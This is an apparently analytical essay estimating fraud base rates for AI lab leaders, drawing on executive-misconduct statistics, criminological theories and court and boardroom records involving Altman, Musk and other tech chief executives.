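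In *Does financial reporting misconduct pay off even when discovered?*, Amiram, Huang and Rajgopal (2018) found weaker penalties in more recent cases. They examined serious cases from 2003 to 2015 and found that 39% of the executives lost their jobs when the misconduct came to light. Of those, 64% found new ones, usually at small private companies. About 26% of all the executives came out ahead financially despite being caught.

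On average, executives gained $10 million from the misconduct and lost $26.7 million when it was exposed. If the gain is the same whether or not they are caught, misconduct pays on average whenever the chance of exposure is below 10 ÷ 26.7, or about 37%. Dyck and colleagues estimate that one fraud in three comes to light, which is just below that threshold.

That comparison makes misconduct look more attractive than it is. Amiram and colleagues left executives under criminal investigation out of their SEC cases and did not assign a monetary value to disgrace. Only 2.7% of the executives in the SEC cases gained more than they lost, compared with 32% in the restatement cases. Nobody had formally alleged fraud in the restatement cases, and some of those executives may have been innocent. Even so, executives of public companies seem to have more to lose than startup founders, whose careers generally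 survived accusations of fraud.

### How much deception dismissals miss

A chief executive's lie appears in these records only if someone discovers it, the board dismisses the chief executive for it, and the company discloses the reason. The records must therefore omit many lies.

SEC accounting cases imply that each year about 0.55% of large companies' chief executives become involved in a fraud for which the agency later names them. That is more than three times exechange's rate for misconduct of every kind, and about 37 times its rate for breaches of fiduciary duty. The comparison is rough, because the SEC figure comes from an earlier period with different companies and more enforcement. But chief executives whom the SEC names usually lose their jobs, so given the size of the gap, many probably leave with a different reason on record or no reason at all.

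Boards punish roughly 0.2% of chief executives for deception each year, or 2% over ten years in the job. This rough estimate multiplies the 0.5% a year from Gentry and colleagues by the 34% of Larcker and Tayan's incidents that involved lying. It is better treated as a minimum than as an estimate of how many chief executives deceive their boards.

The undercount is probably larger for founders, because boards rarely remove them even after false accounts are discovered. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg control enough votes to stay in charge, so the fact that they haven't been dismissed is almost no evidence of honesty.

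## Criminological theories of elite offenders

Criminologists have several explanations for why people with so much to lose risk committing fraud. These explanations differ on which AI lab leaders would be most tempted to deceive.

### Counts of corporate lawbreaking

The criminologist Edwin Sutherland introduced the idea of white-collar crime in 1939. For his book *White Collar Crime* (1949), he searched the legal records of the 70 largest American industrial and commercial companies. *Reimagining Sutherland 80 years after white-collar crime* (Simpson, 2019) reports that he found 980 decisions against them over an average of about 45 years, or 14 per company. All but two of the companies had at least two. At that rate, a company would receive about three adverse decisions during a chief executive's ten-year tenure, though the executive may not have lied to anyone.

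Sutherland counted price fixing and breaches of labour law as well as fraud, and only 158 of the decisions came from criminal courts. In an earlier count, criminal courts had made only 49 of 547 decisions, and Sutherland (1945) argued that the other 498 concerned crimes too. The legal scholar Paul Tappan objected that conduct is a crime only if it meets the standards of criminal law, such as intent and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The decisions were against companies, and in one case that Sutherland describes, a court convicted several car manufacturers but acquitted all their directors and executives.

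Marshall Clinard and Peter Yeager repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the 1970s. Their dataset, *Illegal Corporate Behavior, 1975-1976* (1984), covers the 582 largest listed American companies outside heavily regulated industries such as banking and utilities. About 60% of these companies faced at least one federal action in two years, and a minority committed most of the violations. *Corporate Violations*, by Clinard, Yeager and Clinard, explains that financial offences were only one of six categories, alongside administrative, environmental, labour, manufacturing and unfair trade violations.

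Later research has found the same concentration. Simpson cites a study of 547 Dutch chemical companies in which 6.9% of the companies committed 24.5% of the safety violations. Those companies may have a worse culture, but inspectors may also visit known offenders more often. Either way, an average rate overstates the risk at most companies and understates it at a few.

None of these figures measures how often chief executives commit fraud, but who runs a company does seem to affect how often it breaks the law. Kutter used enforcement actions by more than 50 American agencies and found that the likelihood, frequency and severity of misconduct varied with who was chief executive. The effect was stronger for non-financial offences, which fraud statistics mostly leave out.

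### Pressure, associates and excuses

Donald Cressey, a student of Sutherland's, interviewed prisoners who had embezzled money. In his 1953 book *Other People's Money*, he concluded that they had a financial problem they felt they couldn't share, saw a chance to solve it secretly by abusing a position of trust, and found a way to keep thinking of themselves as honest. Many told themselves they were only borrowing the money. Auditors now call this combination of pressure, opportunity and rationalisation the fraud triangle.

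Cressey's theory predicts that fraud will not happen if the problem, the opportunity or the excuse is missing. His interviews can't establish this, because he spoke only to people who had been caught, and they could have invented their excuses afterwards. A proper test would need to show that the excuse came before the crime, and compare embezzlers with people who had the same problem and opportunity but stayed honest.

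Sutherland thought people learned crime from their associates, who taught them the methods and the justifications. A food manufacturer in his book hired a chemist to check its advertisements. When the chemist called some claims "dishonest" or "fraudulent", a manager told him to write instead that making them "would not be good policy". A newcomer who uses such language for years may stop noticing that the claims are dishonest.

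If Sutherland was right, misconduct should spread as people change jobs, and newcomers should feel more shame than veterans. He found more shame among younger businessmen, but his evidence was anecdotes, not a count. He also argued that businessmen lost status for breaking the business code, not the law. The railway chairman Leonor Loree allegedly made $144,707 by secretly buying shares that his company planned to buy. He handed over the profit under threat of a lawsuit, and the New York Chamber of Commerce later elected him president.

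Strain theory, which the sociologist Robert Merton proposed in 1938, holds that people break rules when they can't reach an important goal by legitimate means. For a chief executive, the goal might be a growth target. Harris and Bromiley found that companies that fall short of their aspirations misreport more often. But Simpson cites research in which the risk of offending was higher both for declining companies in weak industries and for growing companies in growing ones. Growing companies can also be under strain if expectations rise faster than they grow, but a theory that counts both success and failure as strain is very hard to disprove.

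Gresham Sykes and David Matza, who were trying to explain juvenile delinquency, asked in 1957 how people who generally accept the law manage to break it. They listed five excuses, which they called "techniques of neutralisation". Offenders deny responsibility, deny that anyone was hurt, claim the victim deserved it, attack their accusers, or appeal to a higher loyalty. If the theory is right, someone with a ready excuse will offend more than someone with the same temptation and no excuse.

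The appeal to a higher loyalty could be especially persuasive at an AI lab. A leader who believes that a reckless rival would endanger humanity might decide that misleading a regulator is the lesser evil. Sam Bankman-Fried could have used his plans to give his fortune to charity as a similar excuse, though that doesn't prove they were his motive. Honest and dishonest leaders can both have an idealistic mission, so it is weak evidence of a leader's honesty or dishonesty.

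### Control and deterrence

Charles Tittle's control balance theory, published in 1995, compares how much control people exercise with how much others exercise over them. People with a deficit of control tend to submit or rebel. People with a surplus expect little resistance, so they tend to exploit others, often indirectly, for example by having a subordinate falsify a report.

*Control Balance and Exploitative Corporate Crime* tested this with 87 business students, who read about a manager ordering a new employee to inflate sales figures. Control surpluses were associated with sales fraud, but control deficits were not. This supports Tittle's theory, but a student's control surplus is tiny compared with that of a founder who holds most of the votes in a large company.

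Nicole Leeper Piquero, Lyn Exum and Sally Simpson (2005) studied whether the desire for control, as distinct from having it, is linked to corporate crime. They gave 13 executives and 33 business students three scenarios, about price fixing, pollution and bribery. Those with a stronger desire for control were more willing to break the law. Simpson suggests that such people are especially prone to offend when they also overestimate how much control they have, because they feel infallible. The sample of 46 is too small to show how large the effect is.

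Deterrence theory holds that people offend when the expected gain exceeds the expected penalty, so quicker, more certain or more severe punishment should reduce crime. The evidence for this among executives is mixed. *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence* (Braithwaite and Makkai, 1991) compared what the chief executives of Australian nursing homes said about the risk of punishment with their homes' compliance. Only one measure of legal punishment had the predicted effect, and deterrence worked no better on owners or on the heads of for-profit homes than on other chief executives.

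Many managers may not make the calculation at all. The managers interviewed for *Corporate Crime Deterrence and Corporate Control Policies* generally did not think about punishment when they made ethical choices at work. When they did consider the law, they thought of offences such as embezzlement and bribery.

### Experiments with managers

Researchers can't offer executives a real chance to commit fraud, so they use vignettes, short descriptions of a business decision with details that vary at random. In *Why Managers Fail to Do the Right Thing*, Smith, Simpson and Huang (2007) gave 78 American managers and business students three vignettes each. In each vignette, a manager fixes prices, pays a bribe or breaks pollution limits. Respondents rated their chance of doing the same from 0 to 10, where 10 meant certainty.

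The average answer was 1.57, or a chance of about 16%. Sixty percent of respondents put their chance of price fixing at 10% or more, compared with 47% for pollution and 42% for bribery. These figures are surprisingly high for openly illegal acts.

The threat of legal action had no direct effect on the answers. Respondents were less willing to offend if they thought the act was wrong, or if they expected to lose their job or the respect of people close to them if it became known. The law may still matter indirectly, by shaping what people consider wrong. But these opinions were not assigned at random, and someone may call price-fixing acceptable because they are already willing to do it.

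The details that did vary at random are better evidence of cause and effect. Respondents were more willing to offend when a supervisor had ordered the act, which fits the excuse of denying responsibility. *Low Self-Control, Organizational Theory, and Corporate Crime* (Simpson and Piquero, 2002) also found that orders increased willingness, while signs of poor self-control made no difference. A chief executive has no supervisor to blame, but could blame investors or competitors. A dishonest chief executive can also lead many employees to offend by ordering them to do so.

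In an earlier experiment on four kinds of corporate crime, Raymond Paternoster and Simpson (1996) found that people with strong moral objections were unwilling to offend whatever they stood to gain or lose. Threats of punishment or disgrace worked mainly on people with weak objections. By contrast, Grasmick and Green (1981), in *Deterrence and the Morally Committed*, interviewed 400 adults about eight offences, including theft, and concluded that legal threats deterred people at every level of moral commitment. The results could differ because the studies covered different offences or different people.

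*An Empirical Assessment of Corporate Environmental Crime-Control Strategies* (Simpson, Gibbs and colleagues, 2013) found a larger role for the law. The study collected 237 answers from 161 people about two environmental offences, including the release of a toxic substance into a waterway. Credible legal penalties and the risk that colleagues would find out had the most influence on their answers. More than three-quarters of the respondents regularly made environmental decisions at work, so they may have known better than most managers how the law is enforced.

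All these experiments measure what people say they would do. Respondents may hide their willingness to break the law, or underestimate how willing they would be with a job at stake. Simpson and her colleagues cite evidence both for and against a close link between stated intentions and conduct. Participation was also a problem, since only three of the 48 companies they asked agreed to take part, and one of those later withdrew. The 16% is therefore not a base rate for misconduct, but the experiments are still useful for comparing one influence with another.

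### Drifting into fraud

Many frauds may not begin with the clear choice to break the law that a vignette presents. Schrand and Zechman (2012), in *Executive Overconfidence and the Slippery Slope to Financial Misreporting*, read the SEC's descriptions of 49 accounting cases. In 13, including Enron, the main motive was personal gain and the SEC made at least one executive give up illegal profits. The other 36 typically began with an optimistic figure that may have been an honest misjudgement, or a small exaggeration that executives expected future profits to cover. When those profits didn't arrive, the executives had to admit the error or tell a bigger lie.

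In these 36 cases, the median misstatement grew by 18% in the second year and 26% in the third. At those rates, an overstatement of $10 million would reach almost $15 million. Real profits fell by 38% in the first year at the median company in this group, and by 31% at similar companies without an SEC case. Bad luck therefore explains little of why these companies misreported and the others did not, since both groups had suffered.

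Schrand and Zechman call only the 13 cases "frauds", but the later misstatements in the other 36 were intentional too, so many of those cases also fit the usual definition of fraud. Their result is about how fraud starts, so it does not mean that three-quarters of SEC cases are innocent mistakes.

The evidence that overconfidence starts the drift is weaker. Companies in the group of 36 were hiring while their results got worse, which suggests that their executives expected a recovery. These executives also had less performance-related pay than their counterparts elsewhere, which some economic models associate with mild overconfidence. But they generally did not differ in education or gender, two other possible signs of overconfidence. Overconfidence did predict SEC cases in a sample of companies from many industries and in a sample of 92 technology companies, though only eight of those 92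 had a case.

In the 13 frauds, unlike the others, executives kept falsifying the accounts even after real performance had stopped falling. At least one executive went to prison in more than 45% of these cases, compared with 14% of the others. Famous frauds may therefore give a misleading picture of the typical fraud, in which nobody planned a large deception at the start.

### Predictions for AI lab leaders

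| Theory | When a lab leader would be most likely to deceive | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud triangle | When the leader has a secret problem, an opportunity and an excuse | Fraud by a leader who lacked one of the three |
| Learning | When close colleagues treat misleading claims as normal | Misleading practices don't spread as people change labs |
| Strain | After the lab falls behind a rival or runs short of money | Deception is just as common in comfortable periods |
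| Neutralisation | When the leader has a cause that seems to excuse it | Leaders without an excuse deceive just as often |
| Control balance | When nobody can overrule the leader | Leaders whom a board can dismiss deceive just as often |
| Deterrence | When exposure is unlikely or the penalty is small | Better inspections and larger penalties change nothing |
| Overconfident drift | After an optimistic public promise fails | The leader knew that the first claim was false |

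Strain theory and control balance theory conflict most clearly. Control balance theory predicts more risk from Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, because no board can remove them against their will. Strain theory predicts more risk at OpenAI, which depends on investors' continued confidence, than at Meta, which can pay for AI with advertising revenue. Neither prediction is evidence that any of these people has deceived anyone.

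Five companies are too few for a statistical test, but changes within one company could provide evidence. If a lab's safety reports became less accurate after its leader gained secure control, while its finances stayed healthy, that would favour control balance theory. Anthropic's stock market listing would be a poor test, because it strengthens the founders' voting power and brings more outside scrutiny at the same time.

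Deterrence theory and neutralisation theory suggest different remedies. If lab leaders weigh the risk of punishment against the gain from misreporting, raising SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million should make their reports to the state more accurate. Leaders who think the fate of humanity is at stake might ignore even a much larger fine, but they might still fear exposure, since a scandal would damage their cause. Inspections could therefore work on both kinds of leader.

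Internal documents could help separate overconfidence from deliberate deception. If a lab's private forecasts are as optimistic as its public ones, its leader is probably mistaken, but if they are much more pessimistic, the leader may be deceiving the public. Comparing what the leader tells different audiences would also help. An overconfident leader should be too optimistic with everyone, about both the technology's power and its safety. A leader who tells investors that a model can do the work of a skilled hacker, and tells a regulator in the same month that it can't, is probably deceiving one of them.

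## The legal and boardroom record of AI lab leaders

Sam Altman and Elon Musk both went through trials in 2026 in which their honesty was a central issue. The evidence about them and the other lab leaders ranges from a jury verdict to untested complaints. A jury decides after both sides have challenged the evidence. A witness under oath risks prosecution for lying but can still be mistaken. A settlement usually leaves the facts undecided, and a complaint gives only one side's account.

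### OpenAI's board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. OpenAI (2023) announced that the directors had concluded he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered their oversight. This was the directors' finding, not a court's, and the announcement gave no examples. Much of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. Fortune (2023) reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had taken part in the dismissal, said he regretted his role.

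Helen Toner, another of those directors, gave examples in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety processes several times. These were unsworn allegations. Bret Taylor, who became chairman when Altman returned, replied that an outside review had found that safety concerns did not cause the dismissal.

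The law firm WilmerHale carried out that review, reading more than 30,000 documents and interviewing dozens of people. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, and the directors' announcement accurately described their decision and the reasons for it. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Altman apologised at the time for how he had handled a dispute with one former director.

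Both sides can cite this review. It confirms that the directors believed Altman had not been candid, but the summary doesn't say whether they were right or whether he was honest. Conduct that did not require dismissal could still have included lying, since a board may keep a chief executive who has lied to it. WilmerHale also reported to a committee of Taylor and Larry Summers (OpenAI, 2023), who had both joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back.

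### Testimony in Musk v. Altman

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, its president Greg Brockman, Altman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in Oakland in April 2026. On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026).

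The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit and did not decide the allegations. The verdict therefore does not show whether Altman deceived anyone. Musk called the result a technicality and said he would appeal.

The testimony is more informative. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, and found that his account did not match Altman's, according to a Reuters report quoted by the fact-checking site Lenz.

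Murati knew first-hand that the accounts differed, but she only inferred that Altman had lied. He could have misunderstood the lawyers, or Kwon could have told the two of them different things. Still, this is a specific claim about a safety check from someone in a position to know. Murati now runs a competing AI company, which gives her a possible motive to damage Altman. But she testified that she had wanted him to stay as chief executive in 2023 and had pressed the directors to justify his dismissal, according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*.

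Another former director, Shivon Zilis, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with them. Her testimony supports part of Toner's account, although she works for Neuralink, another of Musk's companies.

Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who had said that Altman misled or lied to people. Not all of their accounts are independent. Sutskever spent more than a year collecting examples of Altman's failings as a leader, but he said in a 2025 deposition that many of the screenshots in his memo to the directors came from Murati, who also testified.

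Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. Achiam's experience is limited evidence of Altman's honesty, because someone who deceives a few people on important matters can be honest with everyone else.

### Altman's outside investments

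Documents from the trial also showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. In a letter of 8 May 2026, the House Oversight Committee (2026) asked him for documents on conflicts of interest. The committee cited press reports that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a nuclear fusion company where he had invested $375 million of his own money in 2021. The deal would reportedly have valued Helion at about $35 billion, more than six times its previous value.

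The letter opened an inquiry and made no finding. Altman testified that he generally stepped aside from decisions in which he had a conflict. Taylor called him "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. If the directors knew about his Helion stake, Altman did not deceive them about his interest in the proposal, though it might still have been a bad deal for OpenAI. Several Republican state attorneys general nevertheless accused him of "a history of self-dealing" and asked the SEC to investigate before OpenAI sells shares to the public.

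### State suits over ChatGPT's safety

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June 2026. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable, including for teenagers, while knowing that it was dangerous. It also alleges that Altman personally chose which features to release. The ten counts include fraudulent misrepresentation, according to PPC Land (2026).

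Eight more states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October. They allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect but that it has built protections for young users that many competitors lack.

The claims in all nine suits are still allegations, and even a victory for the states might be weak evidence about Altman's honesty. Florida's consumer protection law does not require proof that a company meant to deceive. The fraud count is harder to prove, because the state has to show that someone knew a statement was false. One of Altman's statements in the complaint is that GPT-5 was like having a team of PhD-level experts in your pocket, which a court could easily dismiss as puffery. A false claim that a model had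 passed a particular safety test would be much stronger evidence of dishonesty.

Florida's complaint also quotes a New Yorker article in which a board member says Altman "is unconstrained by truth", but quoting the remark in a lawsuit adds no evidence that it is true.

### Musk and the Twitter investors

The clearest finding against any of these leaders comes from Musk's purchase of Twitter. In April 2022 he agreed to pay $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion, and waived his right to inspect the company first. He planned to use Tesla shares to fund the purchase, but their price then fell. On 13 May he tweeted that the deal was "temporarily on hold" until he received details about fake accounts. Twitter's shares fell 9.7% that day and 18% over two trading days.

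The Twitter deal was not on hold. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Post-Trial Motions* (2026) cites one of Musk's bankers at Morgan Stanley, who testified that he had never told the team to stop work. Musk also admitted that, before he signed the agreement, he had thought Twitter was understating its number of fake accounts.

On 20 March 2026 a jury found that this tweet and another on 17 May had misled investors. The jurors rejected two other claims, deciding that a remark Musk made on a podcast was an opinion (Michigan Public, 2026) and that investors had not proved an overall scheme to defraud them. The jury set damages at $3 to $8 a share depending on the day, and one of the investors' lawyers estimated the total at $2.6 billion (The D&O Diary, 2026).

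In July, Judge Charles Breyer upheld the verdict on the first tweet but threw out liability for the second, without ruling that the second was true. Twitter's shares had not reacted to that tweet, so investors could not show that it had cost them money.

The jury could find against Musk if he knew the tweet was false or was deliberately reckless about whether it was true. The verdict therefore doesn't establish that he knowingly lied, although Breyer thought the evidence supported that conclusion. Musk had a motive, since he had told his biographer that the deal might work out at "literally half" the price. He also acted in private as though the deal was going ahead.

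Musk told the jury that he had never said the deal was cancelled, but conceded that the tweet "may not be my wisest", according to Fortune (2026). In November he asked the Ninth Circuit to overturn the verdict. He argues that nothing tied the fall in the share price to a false statement and that the investors should not have been allowed to sue as a class (The News International, *Elon Musk takes Twitter fraud verdict fight to US appeals court*, 2026).

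Musk was the buyer in this deal, not Twitter's chief executive. A database that lists suits by company could record the case under Twitter, even though the investors did not accuse Twitter's managers. A fraud rate for the companies Musk runs could then omit the case.

### Musk and the SEC

In January 2025 the SEC sued Musk for failing to disclose on time that he owned more than 5% of Twitter. It alleged that he bought $500 million of shares after the deadline and saved $150 million, because the price would have risen if other investors had known about his stake. In a settlement, Musk's trust agreed to pay $1.5 million without admitting or denying the allegations, and the SEC agreed to drop its case against him personally, according to the SEC's *Elon Musk and Elon Musk Revocable Trust Dated July 22, 2003* (2026).

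Judge Sparkle Sooknanan approved the settlement in July 2026 despite "significant misgivings". Musk is the trust's only trustee and beneficiary, and the SEC admitted it had never settled this kind of case with a trust alone. The SEC had also given up its claim to the $150 million. Sooknanan suggested that the SEC had brought in the trust only so that Musk could say there was no penalty against him, according to *Elon Musk's judge has 'significant misgivings' about $1.5 million Twitter settlement* (Gerut, 2026). The SEC replied that this was the largest penalty it had ever obtained for such a violation and that it wanted to avoid the cost and risk of appeals.

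The penalty is 1% of the alleged saving, so if the allegation is true, disclosing late would have been profitable even for someone certain of getting caught. But the violation does not require proof of intent, so the settlement is weaker evidence of dishonesty than the jury's verdict.

An earlier case shows that the outcome can depend on who sues. In 2018 Musk tweeted that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private. The SEC sued him for fraud, and he settled by paying $20 million and giving up the chairmanship, without admitting or denying the allegations. Investors also sued over the tweet. The judge ruled before the trial that it was false and reckless, but in 2023 the jury found Musk not liable. A dataset could therefore record the tweet as an SEC fraud case or as a suit that Musk won.

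In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's 2018 Tesla pay package after finding that shareholders had approved it without being properly told about directors' ties to him. Delaware's Supreme Court restored the pay in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy.

### Cases at Anthropic, Google and Meta

Most of the main cases at the other labs concern the company's conduct, but a few involve its leader. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic could legally train its models on books, but could not build a permanent library from pirated copies. His ruling quoted Dario Amodei, who had wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog" of obtaining books lawfully. Anthropic later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion and said the settlement would resolve their remaining claims. Amodei's remark suggests he was willing to take legal risks, but it is not evidence that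 he deceived anyone.

A case about Google's former social network, Google+, is closer to fraud. In 2018 the company found a flaw that had exposed users' private data, but waited months to tell the public. Investors alleged that Sundar Pichai had read an internal memo warning that disclosure would attract regulators, and had approved a plan to keep quiet. An appeals court ruled in 2021 that much of the case could go ahead. Google settled for $350 million in 2024 without admitting wrongdoing, so the claim about Pichai never went to trial. In a separate case, a court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, but that ruling was against the company and did not depend on anyone lying.

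Demis Hassabis's company, DeepMind, received the records of about 1.6 million patients from a London hospital trust to test an app. Britain's data protection regulator found in 2017 that the trust had broken the law. The finding was not against DeepMind or Hassabis, but DeepMind admitted that it had underestimated how complex the rules on patient data were.

Meta, then called Facebook, paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had described misuse of its users' data as a possible risk when it knew the misuse had already happened. An AI lab would mislead people in the same way if it warned that hackers "could" steal a model they had already stolen. The SEC charged the company, not Mark Zuckerberg, and the company neither admitted nor denied the charges.

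Shareholders did accuse Zuckerberg and other directors of knowingly letting the company break a privacy order, and accused Zuckerberg of selling shares while the public did not know about the problem. The defendants denied this and settled for $190 million in July 2025, on the second day of the trial and before Zuckerberg testified.

Meta also agreed in 2026 to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). In related litigation, Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed claims against Zuckerberg himself in 2024, because controlling a company does not by itself make someone liable for its concealment. Florida may face the same obstacle in its case against Altman, which could explain why its complaint stresses his personal decisions.

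### Broken promises

In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, The Next Web reported. More than 1,000 people signed within a week. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had defended that decision by arguing that stopping while competitors pressed ahead would not help anyone.

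The statement is an opinion about the company, not a finding, however many people signed it. Breaking a promise is fraud only if the person who made it never intended to keep it. If Anthropic's leaders had called the pledge a marketing device in private messages in 2023, that would be evidence of deception. The public change of policy three years later is weak evidence of deception, because competition had intensified by then and could explain the change.

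Google DeepMind faced a similar complaint in August 2025, when 60 British lawmakers accused it of breaking an international safety commitment by releasing a model before publishing details of its safety tests. The company said it was keeping its commitments. Such disputes often depend on vague wording, so a lab can disappoint the public without having said anything provably false.

### What the record can show about six people

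A jury has found that Musk, one of these six leaders, misled investors. That is 17% of the group, but the 95% interval would run from 0.4% to 64% if the six were a random sample of possible lab leaders. The six have also had very different chances to appear in court or boardroom records. Musk has run Tesla, a listed company, for 17 years, while Amodei has run a private company since 2021.

The number of suits against a leader partly reflects how many rich opponents that leader has, because competitors also sue each other. Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets, but a judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take them (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI argued that Musk's own suit against it was mainly an attempt to undermine a competitor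 (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

Lawsuits also uncover complaints that would otherwise stay private. Suppose an honest chief executive has 100 close colleagues, each with a 3% chance of sincerely but wrongly believing that the chief executive lied to them. The chance that at least one of them believes this is 95%, so a single accuser would be weak evidence of dishonesty. Eight accusers would be much stronger evidence, because the chance of at least eight is only about 1% if they formed their views independently. Altman's accusers, however, had worked together and shared some of their evidence.

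Settlements can make a leader's record look cleaner than it would after a trial. Anthropic settled the authors' lawsuit before trial, and Zuckerberg's settlement kept him off the witness stand. A cleaner record may mean that a leader is more honest, or only that opposing lawyers have questioned fewer colleagues under oath. The record is therefore more useful for judging particular claims, such as Murati's account of the safety review, than for ranking the six leaders by honesty.

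## Choosing comparison cases for AI lab leaders

Court and boardroom records are too uneven to rank the lab leaders by honesty, so an estimate for any of them depends heavily on the base rate of fraud in a comparison group. Sam Altman, for example, runs a venture-backed startup that is also one of the world's most valuable companies, and his board once dismissed him, saying he had not been candid. Each of these facts puts him in a different group, with a different rate of fraud.

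### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) says it arises when we can classify something in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. Critics usually raise it against frequentism, the view that a probability is how often something happens in a group. Hájek argues that other interpretations of probability have their own versions of it, including subjectivism, the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. A subjectivist can put the chance that a lab leader has committed fraud at 5% without naming a group. But to explain why it isn't 15%, they will probably have to compare the leader with other people.

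The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest group with reliable statistics. That favours venture-backed startups over companies in general, but it doesn't help when two groups overlap and neither contains the other. Suppose 2% of venture-backed startups commit fraud and 10% of companies worth more than $100 billion do. OpenAI belongs to both groups. Venture-backed startups worth more than $100 billion are a narrower group, but there are too few of them to give a reliable rate.

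Statistical comparison is still worth attempting because it helps prevent a predictable mistake. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues that decision makers treat problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past, an approach called the inside view. Someone who trusts Dario Amodei because of his essays on AI safety is taking the inside view. So is someone who distrusts Altman because of a few hostile anecdotes, since neither person has asked how often people in similar jobs deceive anyone.

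The outside view starts with statistics for similar cases, then adjusts the estimate for what is known about the particular case. In an article in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman gives the example of guessing a woman's height. The best first guess is the average for women in her city, and it should rise if her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team. Kahneman adds that the method works if the reference class is properly chosen. Choosing that class is the hard part of applying the method to AI lab leaders.

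*Taboo "Outside View"* (Kokotajlo, 2021) argues that people should stop using the term "outside view" and say more precisely what they mean, because the term is easily abused and its meaning has been stretched too far. Kokotajlo thought that comparison with past cases works best when there are many of them, and that the person he was responding to had it backwards in saying that forecasts of human-level AI must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen it arrive. By that standard, the outside view is reasonable for predicting whether a lab leader will deceive investors, which thousands of executives have had the chance to do, but much weaker for predicting whether one will lie about a dangerous model.

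People can also easily abuse this method by choosing the group that gives the answer they want. A lab's defender could cite the 1.85% of startups with an exposed fraud, and a critic could cite the economic model in which 60% of chief executives misstate earnings at least once. This risk is a good reason to show several groups side by side rather than give up on comparison.

### Four possible groups

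| Group | Rate | What it counts | Main defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large American public companies | 10% (7–14%) | Companies with a fraud under way in a given year, including hidden ones | Old data, and mostly unproven allegations |
| Venture-backed startups that raised at least $10 million | 1.85% | Startups with an alleged fraud exposed at any time since their founding | Leaves out hidden fraud, and most startups are far smaller than the labs |
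| Newly listed venture-backed companies | 8.6% | Companies that investors sued over alleged deception starting within two years of listing | A sharp fall in the share price can lead to a suit against an honest company |
| Chief executives removed for misconduct | 0.2–1.4% | Chief executives who lose their jobs over misconduct in a given year | Includes affairs and bullying, and leaves out undiscovered lies |

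The rates measure different things over different periods, so they don't show which group is most honest. None measures how often executives deceive a safety regulator.

Large public companies are the best match for Meta and Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic grew up as startups, but the median startup accused of fraud had raised $47 million when the allegation came to light, far less than either lab has raised. Dyck, Fang and colleagues found that exposed fraud was more common among startups with larger first funding rounds. The rate was 1.2% for rounds of $5–10 million and 2.4% for rounds of $50–100 million. The researchers warn that larger startups may simply be easier to catch.

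Newly listed companies will be a better match for Anthropic once it goes public. In a separate analysis of venture-backed companies that had just listed, Dyck, Fang and colleagues found that a suit was 80% more likely at those with dual-class shares. That would raise the 8.6% average to at most about 15%, since the average already includes dual-class companies. Among established companies, dual-class shares give little reason to expect accounting fraud. It is unclear whether the 80% increase applies to Anthropic, because a trust will choose most of its directors.

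Dismissals are the only measure of the four that counts individuals, but they are of little use for Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose secure control of their companies makes them unlikely to be dismissed.

### The chance of fraud at one or more of five labs

Five companies own the leading American labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet. Suppose each has a 10% chance of having a fraud under way in a given year, and that the five chances are independent. The chance that at least one company has a fraud under way is:

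1 − (1 − 0.10)^5 = 41%

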